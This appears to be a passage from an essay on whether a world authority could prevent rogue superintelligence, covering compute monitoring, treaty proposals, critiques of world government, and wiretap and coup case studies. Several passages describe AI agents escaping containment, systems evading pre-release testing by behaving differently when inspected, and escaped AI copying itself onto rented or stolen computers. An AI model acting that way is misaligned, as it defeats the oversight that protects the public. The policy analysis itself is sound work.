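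Of Bostrom's four types, the race to build superintelligence is closest to Type-2a, in which powerful actors have an incentive to do something terrible. His "Castle Bravissimo" example, a variant of the atmospheric ignition story, fits AI better than his main example, a nuclear first strike, because AI developers don't want the disaster. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the air and the oceans, and had needed ten more years of study to be certain. They would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler wouldn't, and they might have gone ahead with the test. Bostrom counts this as Type-2a because each side has a reason to run a risk that falls on the whole world.

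Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see a similar trap in the rivalry between the United States and China. A country that races may lose or provoke a war, as in earlier arms races, but there is also a new danger that everyone loses control of the AI. The first state to reach superintelligence could place itself at the top of a hierarchy of formerly independent states, but if the AI escaped, it might take that position instead.

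The type of vulnerability depends on how much it costs to build the dangerous system. While only a few companies and governments can afford to build one, the problem is Type-2a, and an authority has to restrain those few. If a small group could build one with ordinary equipment, AI would become a Type-1 vulnerability, like "easy nukes", and the authority would have to watch nearly everyone. A world authority would be little help against a Type-0 vulnerability, in which all experts wrongly agree that a system is safe.

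Governments will judge the danger differently, so one permissive country could be enough to cause a loss of control. Suppose every government values winning the race at 1 and losing control at minus 20. Building then looks worthwhile to any government that puts the chance of losing control below about 4.8 percent (1 in 21). If nineteen governments put it at 10 percent and one puts it at 3 percent, that one will build, and everybody will bear the consequences. Strict rules in the other nineteen countries might even make things worse by encouraging developers to move to the twentieth.

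Whether states need to be compelled to hold back depends on what they think they would gain by building advanced AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, treats AI development as a coordination problem in which each player does better by building, whatever the others do. In that case, promises to hold back are worthless without enforcement. But if a superintelligence would escape its builder's control, even the winner wouldn't benefit from building one, and a government that understood this would only need assurance that its rivals were holding back too. Rendall and colleagues observe that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The case for compulsion is therefore strongest if at least one capable government expects to keep control of what it builds.

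The remaining difference is that the offender may be the technology itself. Punishment can deter a company's managers, but it is hard to see what it would mean to an AI system that pursues its own aims. The developer may also not know that anything is wrong. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, cites the "swarm of rogue OpenAI agents" that hacked their way out of containment and into another company in the summer of 2026. Monitoring OpenAI's staff for malicious intentions would have been useless in that case because the threat came from the agents.

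An escaped AI could also copy itself onto rented or stolen computers, so the police might soon have no single site to shut down. An AI is much easier to stop while it is still being trained in a building whose owner and address are known.

### Watching data centers instead of people

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would need a tag on every person, but an authority that wanted to stop anyone from training a dangerous AI could start with chips instead, because today's most capable systems need enormous numbers of them.

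Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, explains in an essay for Persuasion why he thinks this would work. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines TSMC needs, and the American firm Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. Data centers for training and running powerful AI use as much power as small cities, so satellites can find them. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025.

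An authority could use this in stages. It could record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory, check that the chip is where its owner says it is, and compare a data center's power use and activity with what its operator declared. Inspectors would then need to enter only sites where the figures didn't match or where someone was training a very large model. Most people would never meet an inspector, which removes much of the objection to Bostrom's surveillance.

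What a data center is doing is hard to verify, because the same chips can train a model, run a customer service program or simulate the weather. Dasdan describes verification as impossible and lists it, along with the mixing of civilian and military uses, among the reasons AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. "Impossible" seems too strong for the largest training runs, which nobody could run in a basement. The warning applies more fairly to smaller runs and to what a legitimate data center does after the inspectors have left.

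At least three developments could end the advantage:

- Cheaper training. Miotti expects that within a few years superintelligence might need so little computing power that monitoring becomes impossible. He adds that terrorists and other small groups might then be able to build it.
- Hidden or rented chips. Nobody kept a complete register of the chips already sold. Even an honest register would give only a chip's location, when its user may be on another continent.
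- Copied models. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Once thieves have copied a finished model, or its developer has published it, people can run and modify it in places that an inspector of large data centers would never visit.

The US government has already acted on the rental problem. On 16 November 2026 it tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. A world authority could rely on the same narrow supply chain, but the United States currently uses it in its rivalry with China, and China would have to believe that the authority wasn't simply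 export control under another name.

Miotti compares a ban on superintelligence to nuclear nonproliferation, which many people also expected to fail. The comparison gives more reason for optimism about inspection than about whether the ban would succeed. Nonproliferation is considered a success even though nine states have nuclear weapons, but a ban on superintelligence would fail if a single country built one that escaped.

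### An inspection agency for superintelligence

The best-known proposal came from OpenAI, a company that was trying to build superintelligence. In May 2023 three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested in a short post called *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for this technology. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a system, and set security requirements.

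The authority would leave alone everything below the threshold and any question that countries could settle for themselves, such as what an AI may say. The three authors expected companies to adopt parts of the regime voluntarily at first, and national governments to follow.

Inspections would stop rogue AI by catching unsafe systems before their developers released them, but only if the tests were good enough. Unlike uranium, an AI system might behave differently when it is being inspected. Leaders from 20 countries noted in September 2026 that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards. Inspection at release would also come too late for a system that escapes during training or while its developer is using it internally.

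The proposal includes no way to deal with a state that refuses to comply. The actual IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it has no troops and cannot close a reactor. North Korea expelled its inspectors and tested a bomb a few years later. An IAEA for superintelligence would be a world authority only if states gave it powers that the IAEA lacks.

### One laboratory for the world

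A few months later, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much more centralized system in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), with a single institution that would have the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Member states would jointly support the institution, share the benefits, and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere else. Companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks.

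MAGIC is meant to end the race between AI laboratories. A laboratory without competitors could spend ten years checking whether a test might be catastrophic, as Manhattan Project physicists did when they calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, because nobody else would be allowed to run the test. It could also concentrate its security on a single site.

Most of the protection would have to come from the moratorium, and the three authors deliberately left aside both its political feasibility and the detailed rules for enforcing it. A monopoly also wouldn't protect anyone from the laboratory's own mistakes. If its staff wrongly concluded that a system was safe, no second laboratory would have comparable experience to contradict them.

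Miotti asks for less in his recent articles. He wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and prevent it elsewhere, and he says this "does not mean a global regulator". He would start with bilateral agreements, and the West's influence over chips would help verify them.

### A treaty to stop before superintelligence

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, drafted a treaty that would make every state responsible for preventing superintelligence within its borders. MIRI's researchers wanted a coalition led by the United States and China to halt the most dangerous AI development until it could continue safely, while letting people keep using existing AI applications.

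The draft forbids training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires supervision of somewhat smaller ones. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took around twenty times the upper limit. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

The sixteen-chip limit follows from how fast the chips are. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that rate, a thousand H100s would reach the forbidden 10^24 operations in 29 days, while an unregistered cluster just below the limit would need about five years.

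That margin would shrink if training became more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given performance fell tenfold every two years, as in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, then in four years those sixteen chips could do in about 18 days what would take them five years today. The draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient methods and into anything else that brings superintelligence closer. Enforcing those restrictions would again require monitoring what scientists are working on, which is harder than counting chips because a new algorithm can fit in a notebook.

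Parties would enforce the rules at home, and an international technical body would help verify compliance. If a project continues in violation of the rules, the draft allows parties to take direct protective action as a last resort, normally after gentler measures such as sanctions. This gives the treaty more force than OpenAI's proposed agency, but the member states would be the ones to use it. A strike on a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that the treaty's supporters hope to avoid. The draft is most credible if both the United States and China join, because together they could put great pressure on almost anyone else.

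MIRI's researchers believed their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They acknowledged that the political will did not exist and that changes in how developers build AI could make the plan less effective.

### When the first developer becomes the government

The proposals so far assume that governments set up an authority to control AI. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research institute, have studied the possibility that the first project to build AGI itself becomes the authority. The argument in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) has three steps.

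A project that builds AGI has to decide what principles the AI will follow and who may change them. The obvious default is for the project's governing board to have the final say, which would give the board control of the AI and the later systems the AI helps to build. If AI then improves itself very quickly, the project might soon have superintelligence while the rest of the world does not. It could use that lead to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from catching up, so for a time it would decide what happened next.

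Forethought calls this speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much the project relies on outside suppliers. A private company is the least likely to end up in charge, because its own government could watch it and step in. Other countries might hold back a single government by threatening war or cutting off its supply of chip-making parts. This would be harder against a consortium that included the whole supply chain.

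If the first project may turn into a world government, its voting rules matter a great deal. Forethought tentatively favors a project run by a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement. The members would have to renegotiate it after some years, as the founding countries of the satellite organization Intelsat did. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, with larger countries getting more.

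Vote shares need to stay fixed because AI could make very rapid population growth possible, whether through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. Under one person, one vote, the country whose population grew fastest would win. Under one country, one vote, Forethought says that around 100 smaller countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. That figure looks too high, because a country would need fewer than about 3.4 million people to have that much, and only around 60 UN members are that small, but the objection still holds. Forethought accepts that fixed shares could become badly out of proportion as populations change.

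Its reasons for leaving out most of the world are more contentious. One is that the United States is unlikely to give up enough power to make global democracy work, and might go ahead alone if pressed. Another comes from a survey in 24 countries, where 64 percent of respondents said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. But this is evidence about how people want their own countries governed, and they wouldn't necessarily want the same for the world.

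Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people gains eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion gains only about one. On that scale, adding nine people to a dictatorship counts as much as going from 800 million to eight billion. By simple headcount, though, a coalition representing 800 million people leaves out nine tenths of humanity. Forethought replies that neither such a coalition nor a body representing all eight billion would represent future people, animals or digital minds, who could far outnumber everyone alive today. Better forecasts of AI wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about values.

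The plan does less than the others to stop rogue AI because it assumes that people can make AGI follow the intended principles. If they can't, how carefully votes are distributed will not matter much. A coalition could still reduce the danger by leaving fewer rivals in the race. But excluded countries would have strong reasons to steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack the project, so Forethought proposes offering them large benefits and credible assurances of their sovereignty.

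### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Governments have asked for much less than the researchers. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 initial signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, since two of them lead Finland. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Some newspapers wrongly reported 22 countries.

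The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

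Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian account of Stubb's remarks to Politico, quotes him as preferring an IAEA-like body within the UN but keeping other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN label. It also reports that the leaders did not ask developers to slow their research.

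The proposed institution would "convene states" when a system crossed a dangerous threshold, which is far short of what a world authority would do. A meeting could be useful, because governments that have agreed on the facts may act sooner, but a rogue AI might act before they agree. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding, does not create an agency and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

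A former chief of staff at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), writing in IPS Journal, wants the plan to go further, with mandatory risk registers, an emergency mechanism and an independent technical body. She suggests borrowing a voting rule from the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, under which members approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot veto the report on itself. She also points out that international banking supervision works because the officials who meet have roughly the same job at home, but few countries have an AI ministry, and the existing ones cannot investigate or punish companies.

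### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Makes rules | Monitors | Enforces, and how | Owns the most capable AI | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agency (2023) | Yes, above a threshold | Yes, by inspections and audits | Can limit deployment, but has no stated means against a state | No | No voting rule proposed |
| MAGIC (2023) | Members agree on a moratorium | Left mainly to members | Members enforce the moratorium | Yes | Member states collectively |
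| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | Yes, in the treaty itself | Yes, by tracking chips and their use | Parties act at home and, as a last resort, against outside projects | No | Parties, with the United States and China leading |
| Forethought's coalition project (2026) | For its own AI | Not its main purpose | No formal power over outsiders, but perhaps overwhelming power in practice | Yes | Fixed, weighted votes by country |
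| Finnish and Norwegian institution (2026) | Could set standards | Could enable verification | No, it could convene states | No | Left to negotiation |

Only MIRI's draft has a reasonably full plan for what happens when a country refuses, and it relies on powerful members for enforcement. MAGIC would need a similar plan for its moratorium. Forethought's project might gain the power to compel everyone, but only after building the kind of AI that the other plans are meant to prevent or keep under inspection.

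### What exists at the end of 2026

The UN has a scientific panel on AI, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. The panel published its first thematic brief in time for the General Assembly in September, according to Elbalad News' *إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي المتقدمة*. The panel can give governments a common account of the evidence, which a world authority would need, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or order anyone to stop.

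The Security Council also met about AI on 23 September. It is the only international body that already has the legal power to bind every UN member, and it can authorize sanctions or force. It could in principle order a state to close a data center, but the United States and China each have a veto, so it could not compel either of the countries that matter most for AI. Several members warned that the Council's work on AI should not intrude on that of other UN agencies.

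On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl publishes in full. France, Britain and Japan joined this time, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. That partly closes the gap in any scheme that tests a system only before release. The governments agreed to improve incident reporting, but only to explore whether a joint cooperation mechanism would help. National authorities, not an international one, would establish or recognize the safety standards.

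The declaration has few means of enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) says the French presidency's statement contains neither a timetable nor sanctions, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes the absence of the United States, China, Google and Meta. Britain intends to raise AI again when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

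The United States and China have preferred bilateral talks, and in September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and open a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). If an AI escaped in one country, such a channel might give the other some time to respond. It would not give either government a right to inspect the other's laboratories.

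President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders there, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. That falls far short of supporting a common authority that both governments would have to obey.

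Some legislators want to start with national bans. On 8 September, British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would prohibit superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with similar aims. Miotti, whose organization drafted the British bill, reports that more than 70 parliamentarians soon called on the prime minister to adopt it. A national law could stop companies in the country that passed it, but would have no authority over laboratories elsewhere.

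No international body can currently force an unwilling great power to stop developing AI. The US government can do more than any such body because it can use export licenses to keep advanced chips out of other countries' data centers, but nobody can use those licenses to stop the United States.

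## The argument that one authority is a single point of failure

Nobody can overrule the great powers, which is a serious weakness if the main danger is a rogue AI. Critics of a world authority also see this as a safeguard, because when a bad government or a hostile group takes over one independent power, the others can still resist it.

The critics' argument that a world authority would remove this safeguard has four premises:

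1. The authority would hold powers sufficient to control the world.
2. Some person, group or AI could capture those powers.
3. Once that had happened, nobody outside the captor's control could reverse it.
4. The danger this adds would outweigh the protection the authority provides.

### Why reversibility matters most

Every national government has enough power to control its own country, and people have captured them many times through coups, rigged elections and bribery. Hardly anyone concludes that countries should do without governments, partly because most captured governments eventually get free again, sometimes with help from abroad.

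Some made-up numbers show how much it matters whether a captured authority can be freed. Suppose an authority has a 1 percent chance of being captured each year, and freeing it takes ten years on average. In the long run it would spend about 9 percent of its time captured, since 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1) is about 0.09. That would be bad, but people might accept it in exchange for protection from something worse. If nobody can free the authority, the chance that it has been captured is 63 percent after a century and over 99 percent after five centuries. If the yearly risk were 0.1 percent, the chance would still reach 63 percent after a thousand years.

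The result would be lock-in, where those who hold power can keep things as they are indefinitely. Assuming a constant yearly risk may be too pessimistic, because an authority might become harder to capture as it gains experience. But the yearly risk would have to keep falling quickly towards zero for the total risk to stay small.

People inside a captured country can also be outside the captor's control. A court, an army unit that refuses orders, or a new leader who dislikes what he inherits could undo the capture. A world government would have no foreign states around it, so undoing its capture would depend on whether people or institutions like these were still independent.

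The argument is much weaker against a body with narrow powers, such as a treaty body whose members keep their armies and could retake control of it by force. Critics reply that narrow powers tend to grow. The economist Bryan Caplan argues, for example, that a world environmental agency would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental rules affect the whole economy. The same could happen to an AI authority once most of the economy runs on AI, though many international bodies have stayed as weak as their founders made them.

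### All the eggs in one basket

Bostrom, who supplied much of the case for a world authority, also made the case against it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom grants that ordinary states can turn bad too, but he thinks a bad singleton would be worse because it would take everyone down with it: "All the eggs are in one basket." He lists several ways in which other states limit the damage when one state fails:

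- Competition. A state that stagnates or ruins its economy may fall behind its rivals.
- Intervention. Other states might invade it or step in.
- Emigration. Some of its people can leave.
- Borrowing. Technology and science from elsewhere may eventually reach it.
- Example. More successful societies can inspire reform or revolution.

None of these would work in a bad singleton. Bostrom adds that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. A good singleton could maintain different kinds of society in different regions. That would help if the singleton drifted into error, but someone who captured it and saw the regions as a threat could end the arrangement.

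The corrections on Bostrom's list don't always work between states either. Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge regime in Cambodia, but defeating Nazi Germany took a world war that killed tens of millions of people. North Korea has survived for nearly eighty years beside a much richer and freer neighbor, and its nuclear weapons now make an invasion very unattractive. Still, most Koreans live in the South. A world of many states may fail to correct a terrible government, but it usually keeps that government from ruling everyone.

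In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom calls a world government a possible "single point of failure". If a sufficiently harmful ideology or interest group captured it, that could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow experiments that would reveal a better way. A dull orthodoxy that people sincerely believed might have the same effect without a dictator or a coup, since nobody would have seen an alternative.

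The Cato Institute essay *The Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* similarly argues, for readers who like globalization, that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. It also argues that a world government would worsen the problem of voters knowing too little to hold their leaders to account, so elections might not make up for being unable to leave.

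### Why totalitarian regimes have softened

Caplan offers historical evidence that the outside world matters. His chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", a sharp attack on world government, appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Ćirković. Caplan is concerned with totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly all of life, rather than ordinary dictatorships, which mostly want to keep political power.

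Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, though their policies starved millions. Their systems softened only later, when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave laborers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatized Chinese farming, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms escaped his control and ended the Soviet Union. Caplan concludes that totalitarianism ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it, not because they could no longer do so.

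He thinks the most important reason for their change of heart was probably that freer countries existed. Senior officials were especially likely to see those countries for themselves, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then fall behind, and its neighbors might eventually be able to overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian regime therefore has to choose between exposing its future leaders to dangerous ideas and becoming weak.

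A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no better society to visit. Caplan thinks stagnation might make the regime more secure, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against only the changes that threaten it.

Having several independent states is a safeguard only if at least one of them is not totalitarian. Caplan points to George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian states share the world. Their officials wouldn't be disillusioned by looking abroad, because every country would be equally miserable, and each state would only have to keep up with two other stagnant ones.

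Caplan worries less than Bostrom about surveillance because the Soviet government after Stalin kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without a camera in every home. The main threat to it came from skeptics who hid their views and rose through the party. Caplan therefore worries more about brain scans that could expose such people and drugs or genetic engineering that could make everyone docile. He also worries more about treatments that could keep a leader alive indefinitely, and an AI ruler would not need a successor either.

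Caplan's theory rests mainly on two countries, so it is hard to know how far to trust it. North Korea is a difficult case for the theory because the ruling family has twice passed power from father to son without giving up totalitarian rule. Caplan could reply that North Korea is the kind of isolated state he expects to lose in the long run, but that could take a very long time.

### Caplan's probabilities

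Caplan puts the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years, and then last for at least another thousand, at 5 percent. He admits that this involves a good deal of guesswork. He also gives estimates for particular circumstances:

| If, over the next thousand years... | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
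| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening arrives with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The gap between 0.1 and 25 percent is partly a matter of definition, so it is weaker evidence against unification than it appears. A world government can hardly rule over two hundred independent countries, so the 0.1 percent figure was bound to be tiny. The 25 percent figure is more informative, since it implies that Caplan expects three out of four unified worlds to avoid a totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years.

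His estimates are also hard to reconcile. If a single world country has a 25 percent chance of this outcome and the overall chance is 5 percent, then the chance of a single world country can't be more than 20 percent. Yet Caplan writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. Even a 50 percent chance of that would make the overall chance at least 12.5 percent. Perhaps he was thinking partly of a loose union whose members would still count as countries.

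Bostrom suggested in correspondence with Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replies in a footnote that any world government will start out democratic, because major steps towards it will happen democratically or not at all, but he fears what it might become later.

Bostrom had also suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could subjugate the rest. Caplan thought that modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly for that. But if Forethought is right that AI might improve itself fast enough to give one project a decisive lead, keeping two hundred countries would not guarantee that any of them could resist. The world could then end up with a single ruler without agreeing to a world government.

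### When the added danger would be worth accepting

Caplan grants that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he thinks people usually exaggerate such dangers, and he concludes from the history of totalitarianism that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He worries that overblown fears of disaster will become the excuse for a world government. But people can only look back on dangers that humanity survived, so the fact that they overestimated past threats doesn't show that no future threat will be fatal.

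The science writer Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, asks whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this "best-case thinking", because a tyranny could later control the inspectors. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of world government, argues that a single government would help with most of the largest risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, but that a stable tyranny with future mass surveillance would itself be an existential risk.

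Caplan's 25 percent allows a rough comparison. If a thousand years of totalitarian rule would be as bad as extinction, uniting the world would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 25 percentage points to be worthwhile on these grounds alone. If the tyranny would be only half as bad, the reduction would have to exceed 12.5 points. Someone who expects AI to escape human control unless a world authority prevents it could easily believe in a reduction that large, but someone who thinks the chance of escape is 5 percent could not.

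How bad such a tyranny would be depends on one's values. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, while others would prefer almost any future with people in it, because the survivors might eventually escape the tyranny.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

An authority might try to limit the danger by keeping its strongest powers in reserve, as in Bostrom's idea of a surveillance system that stays mostly off until needed. He acknowledges that this would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", meaning that someone could start a police state by switching it on.

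He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines a country with compulsory cameras in every home. For many years, officials switch them on only with a warrant and follow the law scrupulously. But the cameras would be hard to remove, and they would be too powerful in the hands of people who acted out of panic, malice or too much faith in their own judgment. Anyone who seized control of the cameras could switch them on, so leaving them off does not reduce what that person would gain.

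Bostrom gives three replies. Good design could make the system harder to misuse, for example by requiring several independent parties to agree before it can operate. A careful project started in calm times might reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism by preventing a more dangerous project from starting in a crisis. Even if the careful project increased that risk, the protection might be worth it.

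The claim about a crisis would reverse the critics' argument, because it implies that building a surveillance system early could lower the risk of tyranny. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that makes governments build mass surveillance in a hurry, and half of those hurried systems would lead to a lasting tyranny. The risk without an early system is then 10 percent, and an early system would have to carry a lower risk than that. But building one early doesn't prevent the catastrophe, and frightened officials might take the finished system and remove its safeguards. If that led to tyranny in a quarter of the crises, it would contribute 5 percentage points of risk, so the risk from everything that could go wrong in calm years would have to stay below another 5.

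Bostrom's reply also assumes that a hurried project would succeed in building the system, though he says that it would realistically take many years. If a crash program would probably fail, it would pose less danger of tyranny for the early system to prevent, but it would also offer less protection from the catastrophe. He adds in a note that even a well-run system might have faults that show up only after a period of normal use, and might inspire other governments to build copies without the democratic safeguards.

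### The wiretaps in Athens

Telephone networks already contain a small version of such a system, because many have built-in functions that let the police listen to a suspect's calls. In Greece, intruders used those functions to spy on the government. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* from technical documents and testimony to a parliamentary committee.

In early 2003, Vodafone Greece upgraded the software on its switches, the computers that connect calls. The new version, from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson, could copy a conversation to a second telephone line. Vodafone had not bought the separate program that staff would normally use to enter and record each wiretap. The network could therefore tap phones, but it had no list of authorized taps to help an auditor spot an illegal one.

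In August 2004, a few days before the Athens Olympics, somebody secretly altered the software in three of the company's exchanges, and later in a fourth. The rogue code sent copies of calls to 14 prepaid phones. It kept its list of targets in a hidden part of the memory and apparently changed the commands that list active programs so that they would not show it.

The intruders gained access to secrets but no power to give orders. They could listen to about a hundred phones, including those of the prime minister, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, military officers and activists. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unclear how many calls the intruders heard.

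The taps were discovered by accident. In January 2005, text messages from another phone company failed to arrive, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. On 4 March Ericsson reported that it had found unauthorized software. By then the intruders had been in the network for almost seven months. Vodafone's chief executive had the code removed on 8 March.

Outsiders were mainly responsible for discovering the taps. The failed messages came from a different network, and the supplier found the cause. If one company had run all of Greece's phone networks and written its own software, the taps might have lasted much longer.

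The correction was far from complete. Prevelakis and Spinellis criticize Vodafone for removing the code immediately, which is thought to have warned the intruders. Their timeline suggests the intruders may have known sooner, since the intruders' phones made no calls after 4 March. Vodafone later wiped access logs in a routine upgrade and destroyed visitor records at one exchange. The Intercept (2015) reports that the affair stayed secret for a year. Greek investigators eventually linked the taps to the US embassy, but in 2007 nobody could say publicly who had done it.

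### Salt Typhoon

A larger intrusion came to light in the United States in 2024. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to Chinese intelligence, had broken into the networks of at least nine telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon. China denied involvement.

Since 1994, US law has required phone companies to make court-ordered wiretaps possible. The hackers reached some of the systems that handle those orders. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had stolen call records, copied information about law enforcement requests, and gained access to the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. A list of wiretaps could be especially valuable to a foreign government because it might reveal which of its spies the FBI was watching.

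The intrusion lasted longer than the one in Athens. US officials thought it had probably gone on for one or two years, and the equipment maker Cisco later said the hackers had stayed in one network for more than three years. The companies removed them with help from government investigators and private security firms. AT&T and Verizon said at the end of December 2024 that their networks were clear, but earlier that month officials had warned that they could not be sure the hackers were gone.

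Here, too, much of the help came from outside the captured networks. The director of CISA said her agency had first noticed the hackers on federal government systems, before anyone connected them with the telephone intrusions. The government had its own investigators because it had not left all its security to the phone companies. A world authority's surveillance network would also need outside investigators, and there might be none if states had given up their own intelligence services to join it.

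### Who held the Soviet briefcases

The Soviet coup of August 1991 raised the possibility that a captor could give orders to a nuclear arsenal, which is worse than listening through a wiretap. President Gorbachev, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal for authorizing a launch. In *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, Tsypkin (2004) translated testimony that the coup plotters' prosecutors had collected.

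At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, the lines went dead at Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea, where the KGB, the secret police, controlled his communications. The officers who looked after his briefcase were in a guesthouse about a hundred meters away. Their commander asked what was going on, and General Varennikov, one of the plotters, told him the system was supposed to be off and would stay off for 24 hours.

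The colonel in charge of the system in Moscow heard about the failure within about an hour. According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, he asked somebody to look into it and went home as usual. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable. He had already heard about the coup on the radio, so he could guess that it was the real cause. Later that day the General Staff flew the briefcase and its crew to Moscow, with the terminal's memory erased.

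Having a nuclear briefcase did not mean the plotters could use it. Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* reported shortly after the coup that they had held the launch codes for 76 hours, and Bostrom writes in a note to his 2019 paper that coup leaders had all three briefcases at one point. However, Tsypkin reports that after Gorbachev's terminal disappeared, operators in Moscow deactivated the other two. The heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force doubted that the coup would succeed, and well-informed sources suggest they agreed to block any nuclear orders from the plotters.

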